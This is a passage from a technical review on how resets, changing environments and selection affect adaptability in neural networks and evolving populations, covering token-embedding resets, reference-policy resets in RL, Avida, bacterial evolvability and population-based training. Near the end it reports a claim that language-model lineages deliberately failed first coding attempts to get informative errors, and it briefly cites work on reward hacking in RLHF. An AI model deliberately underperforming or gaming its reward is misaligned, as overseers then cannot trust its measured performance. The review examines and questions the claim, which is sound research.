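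The advantage matters most when text is scarce. In earlier work, standard models reached 66.7 per cent with an average of 569 million tokens per language, and 72 per cent with 10.3 billion. Including the new language in the original training can work as well as resets. A standard model of the same size, trained on 100 languages including Thai, scored 60.0 on Thai after ordinary training on the English task. The English model with active forgetting scored about the same.

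The test also closely matches the training. In both, the model has to learn useful embeddings from random ones while it keeps its body. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 6,700 labelled Arabic examples instead, the model with active forgetting scored 34.2 and the standard model 32.8, both about the level of guessing. The method also doesn't produce an inner-loop learner, since the model adapts only when engineers retrain its embeddings. Nothing in these results suggests that, with all its weights frozen, it would handle a page of Thai better than a standard model.

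The frequency of the resets also matters. With a reset every 100 updates, the body had too little time to learn anything useful and the loss stayed high. With a reset every 5,000 updates, training eventually diverged, perhaps because the body had adapted too closely to each set of embeddings.

### Larger and decoder-only models

Chen and colleagues' model had 125 million parameters and learned to fill in missing words. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from those before it. Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram tried the method on four decoder-only models with 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters (*Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer*, 2024). They trained each on 12 languages, then added new tokens for 14 more and trained only the new embeddings and the output layer.

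Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. These are the averages for the largest model.

| Languages | Standard, before adaptation | Standard, after adaptation | Active forgetting, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original training | 20.9 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| Added in adaptation | 26.3 | 26.0 | 24.9 |
| In neither | 28.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 |

Adapting the standard model helped slightly with the added languages but harmed languages in neither group. Active forgetting gave a larger improvement without the harm. After further training on English instructions, the model trained with active forgetting also did best on six of seven multilingual tests. But at every model size, its perplexity over all languages was only 1 to 2 per cent lower than that of a standard model with no adaptation. The models trained on 10 billion tokens, and Aggarwal and colleagues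 say that larger experiments are needed. The result supports the method in decoder-only models but leaves open whether it would help a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Resetting the reference policy of a language model

Reinforcement learning for language models can also involve resets, but these change the reference policy rather than the model being trained. The reference policy is an earlier copy of the model, and training often penalizes the model for moving too far from it. To reset the reference, engineers replace that copy with the current model. The current model keeps all its weights and can then move further from where it began.

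*Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that in long runs the penalty can come to dominate the loss, so updates shrink and learning stalls. Its method periodically resets the reference and the optimiser so the model can keep improving. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference to prevent the opposite problem, a model changing too fast as it learns to give shorter answers.

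*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses what these resets should do. If β is the strength of the penalty, R is the reward and training reaches the best policy in every round, then after k rounds

πₖ ∝ π₀ exp(kR/β),

where π₀ is the original policy. This is the policy that a single round would produce with a penalty k times weaker. For example, if one answer earns 1 more point than another and β is 1, each round multiplies its relative odds by about 2.7, and three rounds multiply them by about 20.

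In experiments, the two approaches did get similar scores from the reward model, the network that rates answers during training. But reference resets produced significantly higher true reward than a weaker penalty. The formula describes only the final optimum, so the difference must come from the path training takes to get there.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when reference resets and the penalty were removed together, so the result does not show how much the resets contributed. None of these four papers tests whether a model learns a new task faster after a reference reset. Resetting only the optimiser probably does even less for adaptability. It had almost no effect in Nikishin and colleagues' agents, because Adam rebuilds its running averages within about 1,000 updates.

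### Choosing what to reset

An engineer can predict much of a reset's effect from what survives it, since only surviving parts can build up an advantage across resets. The last column shows the pressure each reset adds to ordinary training.

| Reset | What survives | What is under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| All weights and the replay buffer | Only the design and settings | Nothing; training starts again |
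| All weights | The replay buffer | Nothing in the network; recovery depends on the stored data |
| The last layer or layers | The earlier layers | Earlier layers, to provide features that a new last layer can quickly use |
| Every weight, partly (shrink-and-perturb) | A weaker, noisier copy of the network | Existing skills, to withstand shrinking and noise |
| Little-used units, wholly or partly | Units that matter to the current task | Individual units, to be useful now |
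| Token embeddings | The transformer body | The body, to work with newly learned embeddings |
| The reference policy | The whole model | Nothing new; the model has more freedom to change |
| The optimiser's averages | All weights | Nothing lasting |

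## What changing environments select for in evolving populations

Individuals in an evolving population die, but their genes survive in their descendants, much as part of a network can survive a reset. Repeated environmental change might therefore select for genes that make the next change easier to handle. Biologists have tested this with simulated circuits, self-replicating programs, bacteria and algae.

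Changing environments can select for two abilities. The first is evolvability, which belongs to a lineage and does not require any individual to adjust. The second is phenotypic plasticity, an individual's ability to develop or behave differently in different conditions with no change to its genes. Biologists often shorten this to "plasticity", but it is not the plasticity that a network can lose during training.

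### Goals that share their parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated circuits made of simple logic gates. Each circuit had a genome, a string of bits that set its wiring, and its fitness was the fraction of inputs for which it gave the right output. One goal was

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. When this goal stayed fixed, evolution typically found compact circuits whose parts did not correspond to the parts of the problem. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between this formula and the same formula with OR in place of AND. The circuits now evolved separate modules. Two of them computed XOR, and a third combined the results. After each switch, a few mutations rewired the third module and left the others alone. One such circuit needed 11 gates, compared with ten for a circuit evolved under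 the fixed goal, so modularity did not make the circuits more compact.

Goals that change but keep the same sub-problems are called modularly varying goals. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) found that random populations reached a goal in far fewer generations under modularly varying goals than under a fixed goal. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that the speed-up grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the time needed under a fixed goal. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up is about five times greater, so it takes only about twice as long when the goals vary.

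The benefit depended on what the goals had in common. Switching between randomly chosen goals usually produced no modules and rarely any speed-up.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested how well the evolved circuits adapted to later goals. Circuits that had evolved under varying goals usually needed only one or two mutations to adapt to a goal from their past, often within a single generation. Circuits that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to reach a similar goal. The varying-goal circuits also adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar sub-goals, and to goals that contained one unfamiliar sub-goal. But on randomly picked goals they were as slow as the fixed-goal circuits, or slower, so their advantage was limited to goals related to those they had evolved under.

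Alternating goals do not always produce modules. In the gene-network model of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even in a version where only half of the target changed. Modularity can also have other causes. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes work by Clune and colleagues on small neural networks that recognised patterns. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments, while adding a pressure for fewer connections produced modular ones. A network's modularity is therefore not good evidence that its environment kept changing.

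### Why alternating goals can separate the parts

The 2009 model uses a grid of weights to turn an input into an output, and has no population. Each weight changes in proportion to the slope of the fitness function, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. The squared error of the output lowers fitness, and so does ε times the sum of the squared weights. The second term is a small penalty on large weights, much like weight decay in a neural network.

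In the simplest case there are two inputs and two outputs. One goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and the other is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first output is a₁ times the first input plus a₂ times the second, so the first goal requires a₁ + a₂ = 1 and the second requires a₁ − a₂ = 1.

| Goal during training | Weights that meet it | Weights at the end, for small ε |
|---|---|---|
| First only | Any with a₁ + a₂ = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
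| Second only | Any with a₁ − a₂ = 1 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Both, alternating | Only (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With a single goal, many pairs of weights give the right answer, and the cost term favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which mixes the two inputs. Only (1, 0) meets both goals, and it is modular because the first output depends on the first input alone. While the weights train on one goal, they still partly reflect the other, so alternating the goals moves them to the modular solution. When the goals stop alternating, the weights slowly drift back to the mixed solution.

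The model also shows a speed-up. If ε is 0.01, the slowest part of the approach to the final weights is about a hundred times faster when the goals alternate quickly (a rate of about 2) than under one goal (0.02). But under one goal the weights give nearly the right output almost at once, and the slow part only reduces their size, whereas the circuits took a long time to reach a fixed goal at all. The model therefore explains the modules better than it explains the speed-up. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the plateaus and local peaks that slow evolution in more complex systems.

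With more inputs, two random goals almost never share a solution, so alternating between unrelated goals leaves the weights at a poor compromise. If the two solutions are close together but not identical, the weights settle near both and move quickly from one to the other after each switch.

### Programs that could not sense the change

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) studied a richer system called Avida, in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each program was a list of 100 instructions. About one in ten offspring had a mutation caused by a copying error. Programs that performed certain logical tasks received more processing time and so reproduced faster.

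The programs evolved in two environments, A and B. Tasks rewarded in A were penalized in B, and vice versa. The programs could not sense which environment they were in, so no individual could adjust its behavior, and the opposing rewards kept a generalist from doing well in both. A lineage could adapt only through mutation when the environment changed.

Kumawat and colleagues evolved 20 populations under each schedule for about 30,000 generations. They then took the most common program from each population, made every possible version with one or two mutations, and counted how many were perfectly suited to the other environment.

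| Schedule | Average time between changes | Median number of mutants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|---|
| Constant A | – | 1 |
| Alternating, slow | 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternating, intermediate | 30 generations | 45,802.5 |
| Random | 30 generations | 16 |

Under the intermediate schedule, about 1.5 per cent of a program's roughly 3 million one- and two-mutation variants were suited to the other environment. These lineages had settled at a boundary where small mutations turn a program suited to environment A into one suited to B. After a switch, they took a median of 3 time units to reach a perfectly adapted form, compared with 19 for lineages under slow alternation. A generation lasts about 10 time units, so the mutants that took over had often arisen before the switch or just after it.

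The random schedule changed as often as the intermediate one, but it drew from 64 combinations of rewards, so any one combination returned only about once every 1,900 generations on average. The difference from constant conditions was not statistically significant. However, the count may understate how many useful mutants these populations had, because it includes only mutants suited to one particular environment. A population exposed to 64 environments might have had useful mutants of many other kinds.

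In a second test, Kumawat and colleagues moved the evolved programs to an environment with 127 new tasks and let them evolve for another 30,000 generations. When every program had the same mutation rate, those from all the schedules did about equally well. This suggests that the useful mutants that had built up under alternation helped only with returning to familiar conditions.

The results changed when mutation rates could also evolve. Offspring inherited their parent's rate with a small random change. From a starting rate of 0.001 per instruction, the rate fell to about 0.000007 in constant environments but stayed near 0.0009 under intermediate alternation. Alternation mostly prevented a decline, although it raised the rate to nearly 0.0002 when the starting rate was 0.0001. In the environment with new tasks, descendants of the original ancestor evolved the ability to do a median of 30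 tasks, those from intermediate alternation about 42, and those from very fast alternation, every three generations, about 18. Giving the evolved mutation rates to programs from the earlier experiment reproduced the differences between schedules, and giving all programs the ancestor's rate removed them.

The more general benefit therefore came from the higher mutation rate, which was the cruder change. A high mutation rate helps with unfamiliar problems because it produces more variants of every kind, but most of them are useless or harmful. It also did not always make lineages more evolvable. When the environments alternated slowly, higher rates reduced the number of mutants suited to the other environment, probably because they favoured programs that mutations could not easily damage.

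*Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* reports that random switching between two growth conditions tended to select for generalists in yeast. One condition had an antifungal drug and glucose, and the other had neither. The Avida experiment had excluded generalists by penalising in one environment what it rewarded in the other.

### Bacteria whose lineages competed

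Selection acts only under current conditions, so it is hard to see how it could prepare a lineage for later ones. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, addressed this by making whole lineages compete. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can make cellulose and form a mat on the surface of its growth medium. Once a mat forms, mutants that do not make cellulose do well, but they use up the oxygen below the mat, which gives mat-formers the advantage again.

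The experiment had four populations, each made up of eight lineages in separate tubes. Each round worked as follows:

1. A single cell type started each tube. The bacteria then grew for six days if they began as mat-formers, or three days if they did not.
2. The researchers spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the opposite type.
3. If they found one, a single colony started the next tube. The lineage therefore had to produce the other type afresh by mutation every time.
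4. If they found none, the lineage was extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place.

The surviving lineages were those that could switch reliably. After up to 80 switches over three years, the populations had three different outcomes.

| Population | Result | Mutation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | General hypermutation, from a broken DNA-repair gene | About 300 times higher throughout the genome |
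| B | One site that mutated very easily | About 10,000 times higher at the site, unchanged elsewhere |
| C | General hypermutation, from another broken repair gene | About 350 times higher throughout the genome |
| D | Died out after a mass extinction at the 48th switch | – |

The site in population B was a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of a gene that controls cellulose production. Cells read genes three letters at a time. One extra copy of the seven letters shifts the reading of everything after it and disables the gene, which turns mat formation on. Removing the copy restores the gene. Adding two more copies also restores it, because the three extra copies total 21 letters, which is seven groups of three. Repeated sequences make the copying machinery slip, so every added repeat makes the next switch more likely.

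Before the surviving lineages spread, the gene had collected 24 mutations. Each had helped the cell by switching it to the type favoured at the time, so no cell had to sacrifice anything for its descendants. Several of the mutations also made the cell read the gene more often, which made slips in the repeated sequence more likely. Many histories of useful mutations were possible, and the extinction and replacement of lineages kept one that happened to make later switches easy. As cells came to switch mainly through changes in the number of repeats, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 per cent per switch.

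Environmental change alone would not have been enough. Barnett and colleagues calculate that all four populations would have died out early if successful lineages had not replaced the failures. In a further experiment, they started with a cell that had one extra repeat, used much smaller populations and allowed only a day for each switch. All the lineages that made the first switch by losing the repeat failed at the next one, while those that gained repeats survived. After ten switches, the lineages had an average of eight extra copies.

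Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, take the experiment as proof that evolvability can itself evolve and is not only a by-product. The experiment does show that this can happen, but under conditions that Barnett and colleagues call contrived. They think disease-causing bacteria may face similar conditions in nature, since few cells pass from one host to the next and the immune system challenges them again in each new host. The precise solution evolved in only one population. Two others mutated faster everywhere, as the Avida programs did, and mutating faster everywhere also damages genes that the cell needs.

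The site mainly helped the bacteria make a switch they had made many times before, though it may also have had a wider benefit. In six-day rounds, 21 per cent of the switches made through changes in the repeats came with another mutation, compared with 6 per cent of those made in other ways. Some of these extra mutations improved growth. A lineage that switches early has more time to adapt to other features of its environment.

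### 105 pairs of environments

Most experiments on evolvability use one pair of environments, so a striking result may depend on which pair the researchers picked. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) tested 105 pairs. Each simulated individual was a row of 22 cells that shared one network of genes. The cells updated their gene activity step by step, using their own state and signals from their neighbours, producing a two-dimensional pattern. Fitness measured how closely the pattern matched a target.

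The targets came from cellular automata, which are simple rules that turn each cell on or off based on its own state and its neighbours' states. The two targets in a pair used the same rule with different starting rows. The target changed every 300 generations over 10,000 generations. Individuals began development from the correct starting row, which gave them a cue about which pattern to make.

Change raised the best fitness a population reached in some pairs and lowered it in others, but it raised the population's average fitness across the whole set of experiments. In the 15 pairs that Petak and colleagues studied in detail, it also produced individuals less sensitive to mutations. They suggest that changing targets drive populations off narrow fitness peaks, where a small mutation greatly reduces fitness, and onto wide ones.

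Parter and colleagues found more robustness of this kind under fixed goals than under varying ones. The difference may come from where each population ended up, since a lineage on the boundary between two solutions is more sensitive to mutation than one on a wide peak. Robustness can help a population adapt later, because harmless mutations accumulate and may become useful when conditions change. The review by Li, Majic and Westmann describes bacteria that first accumulated mutations with no effect on a yellow fluorescent protein. When they were then selected for green fluorescence, they adapted faster than populations without those mutations.

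The 15 pairs also differed in how their populations coped with change:

- In two pairs, individuals evolved phenotypic plasticity. The same gene network read the starting row and produced the matching pattern. Some of these networks also produced the right pattern from starting rows they had never met.
- In two other pairs, populations evolved towards a boundary like the one in Avida. Each individual suited only one target, but a growing share of offspring improved on their parents after a switch.
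- In many of the rest, neither kind of adaptability evolved by the measures that Petak and colleagues used.

The first outcome is the closest of the three to a general adaptive individual. It seems to have required a cue and a pair of targets that one mechanism could produce. Most of the other pairs also met both conditions in principle, but the populations facing them did not evolve it. No obvious feature of the targets predicted whether change would raise the best fitness, but the population's position just before the switch did help predict this. Change tended to help if mutations to the best individual had varied effects on fitness in the coming environment. When the mutations had almost no effect, the population was stuck on a plateau and might do worse than one starting at random.

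Petak and colleagues also tested whether disturbance helps when the target stays fixed. Every 300 generations, they gave every individual a burst of extra mutations. Fitness fell sharply each time, but in 13 of 15 environments both the best and the average fitness eventually rose higher than without the bursts. The bursts helped more reliably than changing the target did. Researchers who attribute better results to a varied schedule therefore need a control with random disturbance and constant tasks.

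### Individuals that adjust

Living organisms can usually sense their surroundings, so change may favour individuals that adjust as well as lineages that mutate. Schaum and Collins (2014), in *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, tested this in *Ostreococcus*, a single-celled alga. They grew 16 lineages for 400 generations at present-day or raised carbon dioxide levels, and in each case the level either stayed steady or changed at random once a week (several generations for this alga). They measured plasticity as the change in a lineage's oxygen production when carbon dioxide rose.

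At fluctuating present-day levels, plasticity rose in 11 of the 16 lineages, stayed the same in two and fell in three. At steady present-day levels, it rose in four and did not change significantly in the other 12. Fluctuation around a raised level increased it in 56 per cent of lineages. A population can look plastic when it is a mixture of specialists, so Schaum and Collins also grew new cultures from single cells of seven lineages. They concluded that the individuals had become more plastic.

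Plasticity also affected later evolution. When carbon dioxide was high and fluctuating, plasticity explained nearly half of the differences in how much the lineages' growth evolved, but there was no clear relationship when the level was high and steady. The experiment is good evidence that fluctuation can favour flexible individuals. However, the alga became more responsive to the same gas that had fluctuated, and did not face an unfamiliar kind of change.

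In the 1990s the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts made a much broader claim, about human evolution, called the variability selection hypothesis. He argued that environmental instability shaped human traits more than any particular habitat did, including the spreading African grassland that earlier explanations had emphasized. On his account, as climates swung between wet and dry, genes for versatility did better over the long run than genes suited to one habitat, which did badly when that habitat disappeared. The hypothesis would explain large brains, varied diets and flexible toolmaking.

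Critics object that the evidence consists largely of coincidences in time. Hominin fossils are scarce, and the first appearance of a species or tool is hard to date, so it can easily seem to match an unstable period. Many climate records also come from the sea floor, far from where the hominins lived. Other mammals went through the same climate swings without becoming nearly as versatile.

The slow pace of climate cycles is another difficulty for the hypothesis. One of the main cycles lasts about 20,000 years, or roughly 800 human generations, so versatility would have to survive long stable phases in which specialists may do better. Faster swings would fit the hypothesis better, because learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay stable within a lifetime. Unlike the alga experiment, human evolution also has no control lineages that lived in a steady climate.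 The hypothesis is plausible, but it is not independent evidence that disruption produces general learners.

### What a single network can share with a population

The tendency towards shared parts can arise in gradient descent, since the 2009 model follows a slope with a single set of weights. Alternating between goals may be unnecessary, because the model behaves as if it were training on the average of its goals when they switch very fast. Mixing both goals into every batch should therefore have the same effect. A deep network may respond differently because it can usually meet both goals in many ways, most of which need not be modular, whereas only one set of weights meets both goals in the small linear example.

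A single network can also become quick at returning to familiar tasks, as the model's weights did when its two solutions lay close together. But an Avida population depends on random mutations, so it needs useful mutants to be common. Gradient descent instead calculates which direction lowers the loss, so a network can be a few updates away from a good solution even if almost no random change to its weights would help. Counting useful mutants is therefore a poor test of a neural network. A better test is to bring back an old task and count the updates the network needs to relearn it.

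It is less clear whether change would make a single network more robust, as it did with Petak and colleagues' populations. A changing loss could move one set of weights off a narrow peak. But in a population, narrow peaks have a further disadvantage, because many mutant offspring born there are unfit. Ordinary gradient descent has no offspring, although the noise in its updates may have a similar effect.

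Mutation rates can evolve only in a population, because variants with different rates have to compete. The nearest equivalent in gradient descent is the learning rate, which an engineer normally sets. A single training run also has no counterpart to the process that shaped the bacteria. If the network adapts badly after a change, no better adapter replaces it, and training continues from its current weights.

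An engineer can supply the missing selection by training many networks and copying the successful ones, but what this selects for depends on when the networks are scored. Barnett and colleagues judged each lineage by whether it could produce the next type within a few days of a change. Scoring networks just before each change would reward skill at the current task, and a network that adapts slowly could still score well if it had enough time to catch up.

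## Selecting among many networks trained in parallel

Population-based training adds selection to ordinary gradient descent. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) designed it to tune hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the learning rate. Their populations of reinforcement-learning agents went through the following cycle:

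1. Between 10 and 80 networks train separately, each with its own random starting weights and hyperparameters.
2. Every 1 to 10 million steps of experience, the algorithm ranks the networks by average reward over their last ten episodes.
3. A network in the bottom 20 per cent discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a random network in the top 20 per cent.
4. The algorithm multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, and training continues.

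Suppose four networks are learning to walk, and in each round the worst copies the best. The last column assumes that each network would keep improving at its current rate if left alone.

| Network | Learning rate | Score now | Gain in last round | Score after three more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 50 | 8 | 74 |
| B | 0.0005 | 58 | 5 | 73 |
| C | 0.0002 | 64 | 2 | 70 |
| D | 0.0020 | 41 | 12 | 77 |

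Network D has the lowest score, so it gets C's weights and a learning rate of 0.00024 or 0.00016. The population loses the network that was improving fastest and now has two copies of the one improving slowest. Without this replacement, the ranking would have been exactly reversed three rounds later.

Jaderberg and colleagues call the method "inherently greedy". They traced the ancestry of two populations, and in both, every final network descended from a single initial network. A network that learns slowly at first and is replaced early therefore has no descendants in the final population.

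Ranking networks by current score can still favour learning when learning already raises that score. In one maze where the agent had to remember the goal's location, selection gradually increased how far back training could link a reward to earlier events. This helped the recurrent network learn to use its memory. The final score was 149, compared with 114 for the best of an equal number of networks trained with random, fixed hyperparameters.

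### Ranking by rate of improvement

The learning rate shows how much greed can cost. Lowering it usually improves a network's score at once, but a network often ends up better if the rate stays high for much of training. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that ordinary population-based training lowers the rate almost from the start. Their variant, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups. One group competes on current score as before. The others compete on how quickly their weights improve under further training, which extra workers called evaluators measure:

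1. An evaluator copies the weights of a network in one of these other groups.
2. It takes its hyperparameters from the best network in the next group along, which is closer to the greedy end.
3. It trains with them and records its score at regular intervals.
4. The algorithm compares this curve with those of other evaluators and gives the original network a higher fitness if the curve rises faster.
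5. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the network that supplied its hyperparameters, that network copies the evaluator's weights.

A weak network often improves faster just because it has more room to improve, so the comparison starts where two curves reach the same score. Suppose one evaluator scores 60, 66, 71 and 74 at successive checks, and another scores 66, 68, 70 and 71. The comparison begins at 66 on both curves and covers three checks. The best scores there are 74 and 70, so the first evaluator is ahead by 4 points. The method assumes that if two networks perform alike and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will finish better.

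Dalibard and Jaderberg tested FIRE PBT on ImageNet with 50 workers, then trained new networks using the learning-rate schedules it had found. The new networks classified 76.5 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 71.7 per cent for schedules from ordinary population-based training and 76.6 per cent for a schedule tuned by hand. FIRE PBT also learned faster and scored higher than the ordinary method on two simulated walking robots.

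This selects for learning ability in a narrow sense. Fitness measures what further training can achieve with a network's weights, which copies inherit, but the task never changes. On ImageNet, the evaluators mostly measured how much a network trained at a high learning rate improved when the rate fell. Such a network is ready for the next stage of the same task but may be no better at learning a different one. To select for plasticity, an engineer could have the evaluators train on a task absent from the main run, like the probe tasks used to detect plasticity loss. Selecting for inner-loop learning would require evaluators with frozen weights and several attempts at each new task.

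### Selecting for varied mutants

Some evolutionary algorithms select explicitly for adaptability. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) identifies Evolvability Search, from 2016, as the first to select for evolvability directly. Evolvability Search scores each individual by how differently its offspring behave, which takes a lot of computation because every individual needs many test offspring. ES-MAML instead scores individuals after an adaptation step.

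Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019), in *Evolvability ES*, found a cheaper way. They started from evolution strategies, a method that keeps one central set of weights. In each generation it makes thousands of copies with small random changes, scores them, and moves the central weights towards the changes that scored well. Evolvability ES uses the same copies but rewards variety among them. If B(z) is the behaviour of mutant z, such as how far to the left or right a robot ends up, one version maximises the variance

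J = E[(B(z) − μ)²],

where μ is the average behaviour of the mutants. Suppose that four mutants of one network end at 10, 10, 9 and 11 metres, and four mutants of another end at −9, −10, 10 and 9. Ordinary selection for distance to the right prefers the first network. The variances are 0.5 and 90.5, so Evolvability ES prefers the second. Another version maximises entropy, a different measure of spread.

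Roughly half of all mutations made a simulated two-legged robot, controlled by about 74,000 weights, run left, and the other half made it run right. On average, these mutants travelled 92 to 94 per cent as far as mutants from ordinary evolution strategies, which rewarded only running forwards. Small mutations could make a four-legged robot travel in nearly any direction, at about 84 per cent of the usual distance.

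Gajewski and colleagues then compared the runner with one trained by MAML. For each direction, they tested 40 mutants of the evolved network and kept the best, and they gave the MAML network a gradient update. Over 12 runs, the entropy version travelled significantly further than MAML, while the variance version did about as well as MAML. MAML had trained on the same two directions, and the evolved network's mutants already covered them, so this tested how quickly each network could return to known behaviours.

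They also started ordinary evolution for walking in one direction from the four-legged robot's weights. After 5, 10 and 20 generations, the resulting robot walked further than one that started from random weights. This is a weak comparison, because the evolved network's mutants could already walk. Starting from a robot trained to walk in some other direction would be a better comparison, since it would show how much of the advantage came from evolvability.

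Evolvability ES doesn't need a changing environment, but the designer has to choose which behaviour should vary. For example, a network whose mutants walk in all directions may have no mutants that can climb.

### Random mass extinctions

In *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) tried to produce evolvability indirectly, by disrupting the population. They divided each population among niches that could each hold a limited number of individuals. At intervals, they wiped out every niche except five chosen at random.

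The niches that survive are random, but a lineage that occupies more niches has a better chance of surviving. If a lineage occupies a tenth of the niches, the probability that it holds at least one of the five surviving niches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If it occupies four tenths, the probability is about 92 per cent. Lineages whose offspring readily move into new niches spread further between extinctions, so they are more likely to survive the next one.

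In an abstract version, each organism had only a position on a 401 by 401 grid of niches and a probability that its offspring would move to a neighbouring niche. This probability represented the organism's evolvability, and offspring inherited it with small random changes. Without extinctions, average evolvability levelled off after about 2,000 generations, when the grid was full. With extinctions every 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 generations, it kept rising, and it rose more when extinctions were more frequent.

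The researchers then evolved neural networks to steer a wheeled robot through a maze and to make a two-legged robot walk. A robot's niche was the square of floor where it ended its run. To measure evolvability, they made 200 mutants of a network and counted how many different squares the mutants reached. With 60 runs per condition, evolvability was significantly higher by generation 5,000 under every extinction schedule (every 300, 600 or 900 generations, or at random intervals). Populations also filled more niches in the ten generations after later extinctions than after earlier ones.

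The effect on skill was less consistent. Populations without extinctions never did significantly better on either task, but only populations on the 600-generation extinction schedule did significantly better than them on both. Mutation rates could also evolve, and the count of squares does not distinguish networks with well-organised variation from networks that mutate more. Higher mutation rates explained the general benefit of change in the Avida programs, and they may explain part of the benefit here. Lehman and Miikkulainen acknowledge that their extinctions were far more severe and frequent than natural ones.

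Deleting random networks during population-based training would probably not have the same effect. Copies of the highest scorers would fill the empty places, so a lineage would gain nothing from being able to diversify. To get the effect, the engineer would have to maintain separate niches and let lineages compete to fill them. Recombining networks may also help. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, local populations evolved towards different goals and refilled empty niches mainly by recombining their genomes. Population-based training does not recombine networks, because each failing network copies just one other.

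### Food that turns to poison

A recent experiment selected individuals that adapt during their own lifetimes. In *Emergent Models*, Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026) evolved agents in a two-dimensional world where every object was food in some phases and poison in others. Phases had random lengths, averaging 300 steps. Food and poison looked identical, so an agent could identify the phase only by eating something. It then received a signal of +1 or −1 for four steps and had to remember the result for the rest of the phase.

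Each test had four alternating phases, and a mirrored test swapped food and poison, so an agent that ate everything or avoided everything gained nothing. Fitness was roughly the square root of the amount of food eaten minus the square root of the amount of poison eaten, which favoured telling the phases apart over eating a lot. For example, an agent that ate 16 pieces of food and 4 of poison would have a fitness of 2, while one that ate 9 pieces of food and no poison would have a fitness of 3.

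Bocchese and colleagues evolved two kinds of controller in populations of 300: a grid of cells that updated each other by a shared local rule, and a small recurrent network. They measured selectivity as (food − poison)/(food + poison), which is 0 for an agent that ignores the phase and 1 for one that eats only food.

| Controller | Generations | All contacts | Contacts more than 6 steps after the last |
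|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of cells | 510 | 0.714 | 0.699 |
| Recurrent network | 260 | 0.822 | 0.796 |

A score of 0.714 means about 86 per cent of what the agent ate was food. The last column is the stricter measure because the signal from the previous meal has gone by then, so the agent has to rely on memory. Both scores remain high, which is good evidence of inner-loop learning, though each comes from a single evolutionary run.

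How the grid does this is less certain. One cell near the reward input stayed high after food and low after poison. The agent chased objects when the cell was high and turned in circles when it was low. Bocchese and colleagues infer that the cell tracks the phase and influences the behaviour. Holding the cell high during a poison phase would test this directly.

The agents had learned only to tell whether objects were currently good or bad, and both cases had occurred throughout evolution. Bocchese and colleagues therefore call the result in-distribution adaptation and consider it weaker than meta-learning. In tests much longer than those used in selection, agents often got stuck. After eating poison, agents with the recurrent network sometimes stopped moving permanently, so they never found out that the food had returned. During evolution, all objects reappeared in new places whenever the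 phase changed, and one might land on or near a motionless agent, so selection had seldom penalised agents that stopped exploring.

### Training data that "survives"

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, make a larger claim about language models. They ran three lineages of a 7-billion-parameter model in simulated computer systems and prompted the model to find and free storage space for backups. The model explored the system, listed strategies and wrote code to carry them out. It had up to three attempts to fix each piece of code that failed. If a run freed space, they used its record to train the next version.

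Despite the title, selection acted on records of behaviour rather than on models. The three lineages did not compete, and each continued through 13 versions regardless of how well it did. This makes the method closer to filtered self-training than to evolution in a population.

The clearest measured result is a gain in skill. In separate tests, the lineage that trained on all its past data freed 3.1 per cent of the available space in version 1, 10.9 per cent in version 2 and 16.6 per cent in version 13. Another lineage, which trained on the three earlier datasets with the best results, reached 11.6 per cent in version 10 but fell to 5.7 per cent by version 13. Each rule for choosing training data was tested on one lineage, so chance may explain some of the difference.

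Dodgson and colleagues also report that the models learned to learn. In the first lineage, the share of code that ran rose from 21 to 85 per cent over the main runs, yet success at the first attempt fell to zero from version 6 onwards. They infer that the models were failing deliberately so that they would get informative error messages. But the training method could produce the same pattern without such a strategy, because it gave equal credit to every step of a successful run, including failed first attempts. A run without errors produced three rows of training data, while one that used every correction could produce nine. Runs with early failures could dominate the data, and the next version would learn to imitate them. In the separate tests, first-attempt success was back at 35 per cent in version 11, so the decline was also uneven.

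Hiding the content of the error messages would help decide between the two explanations. If the later versions had learned to use failures as experiments, their performance should drop more than that of the earlier versions.

### When a population selects for learning

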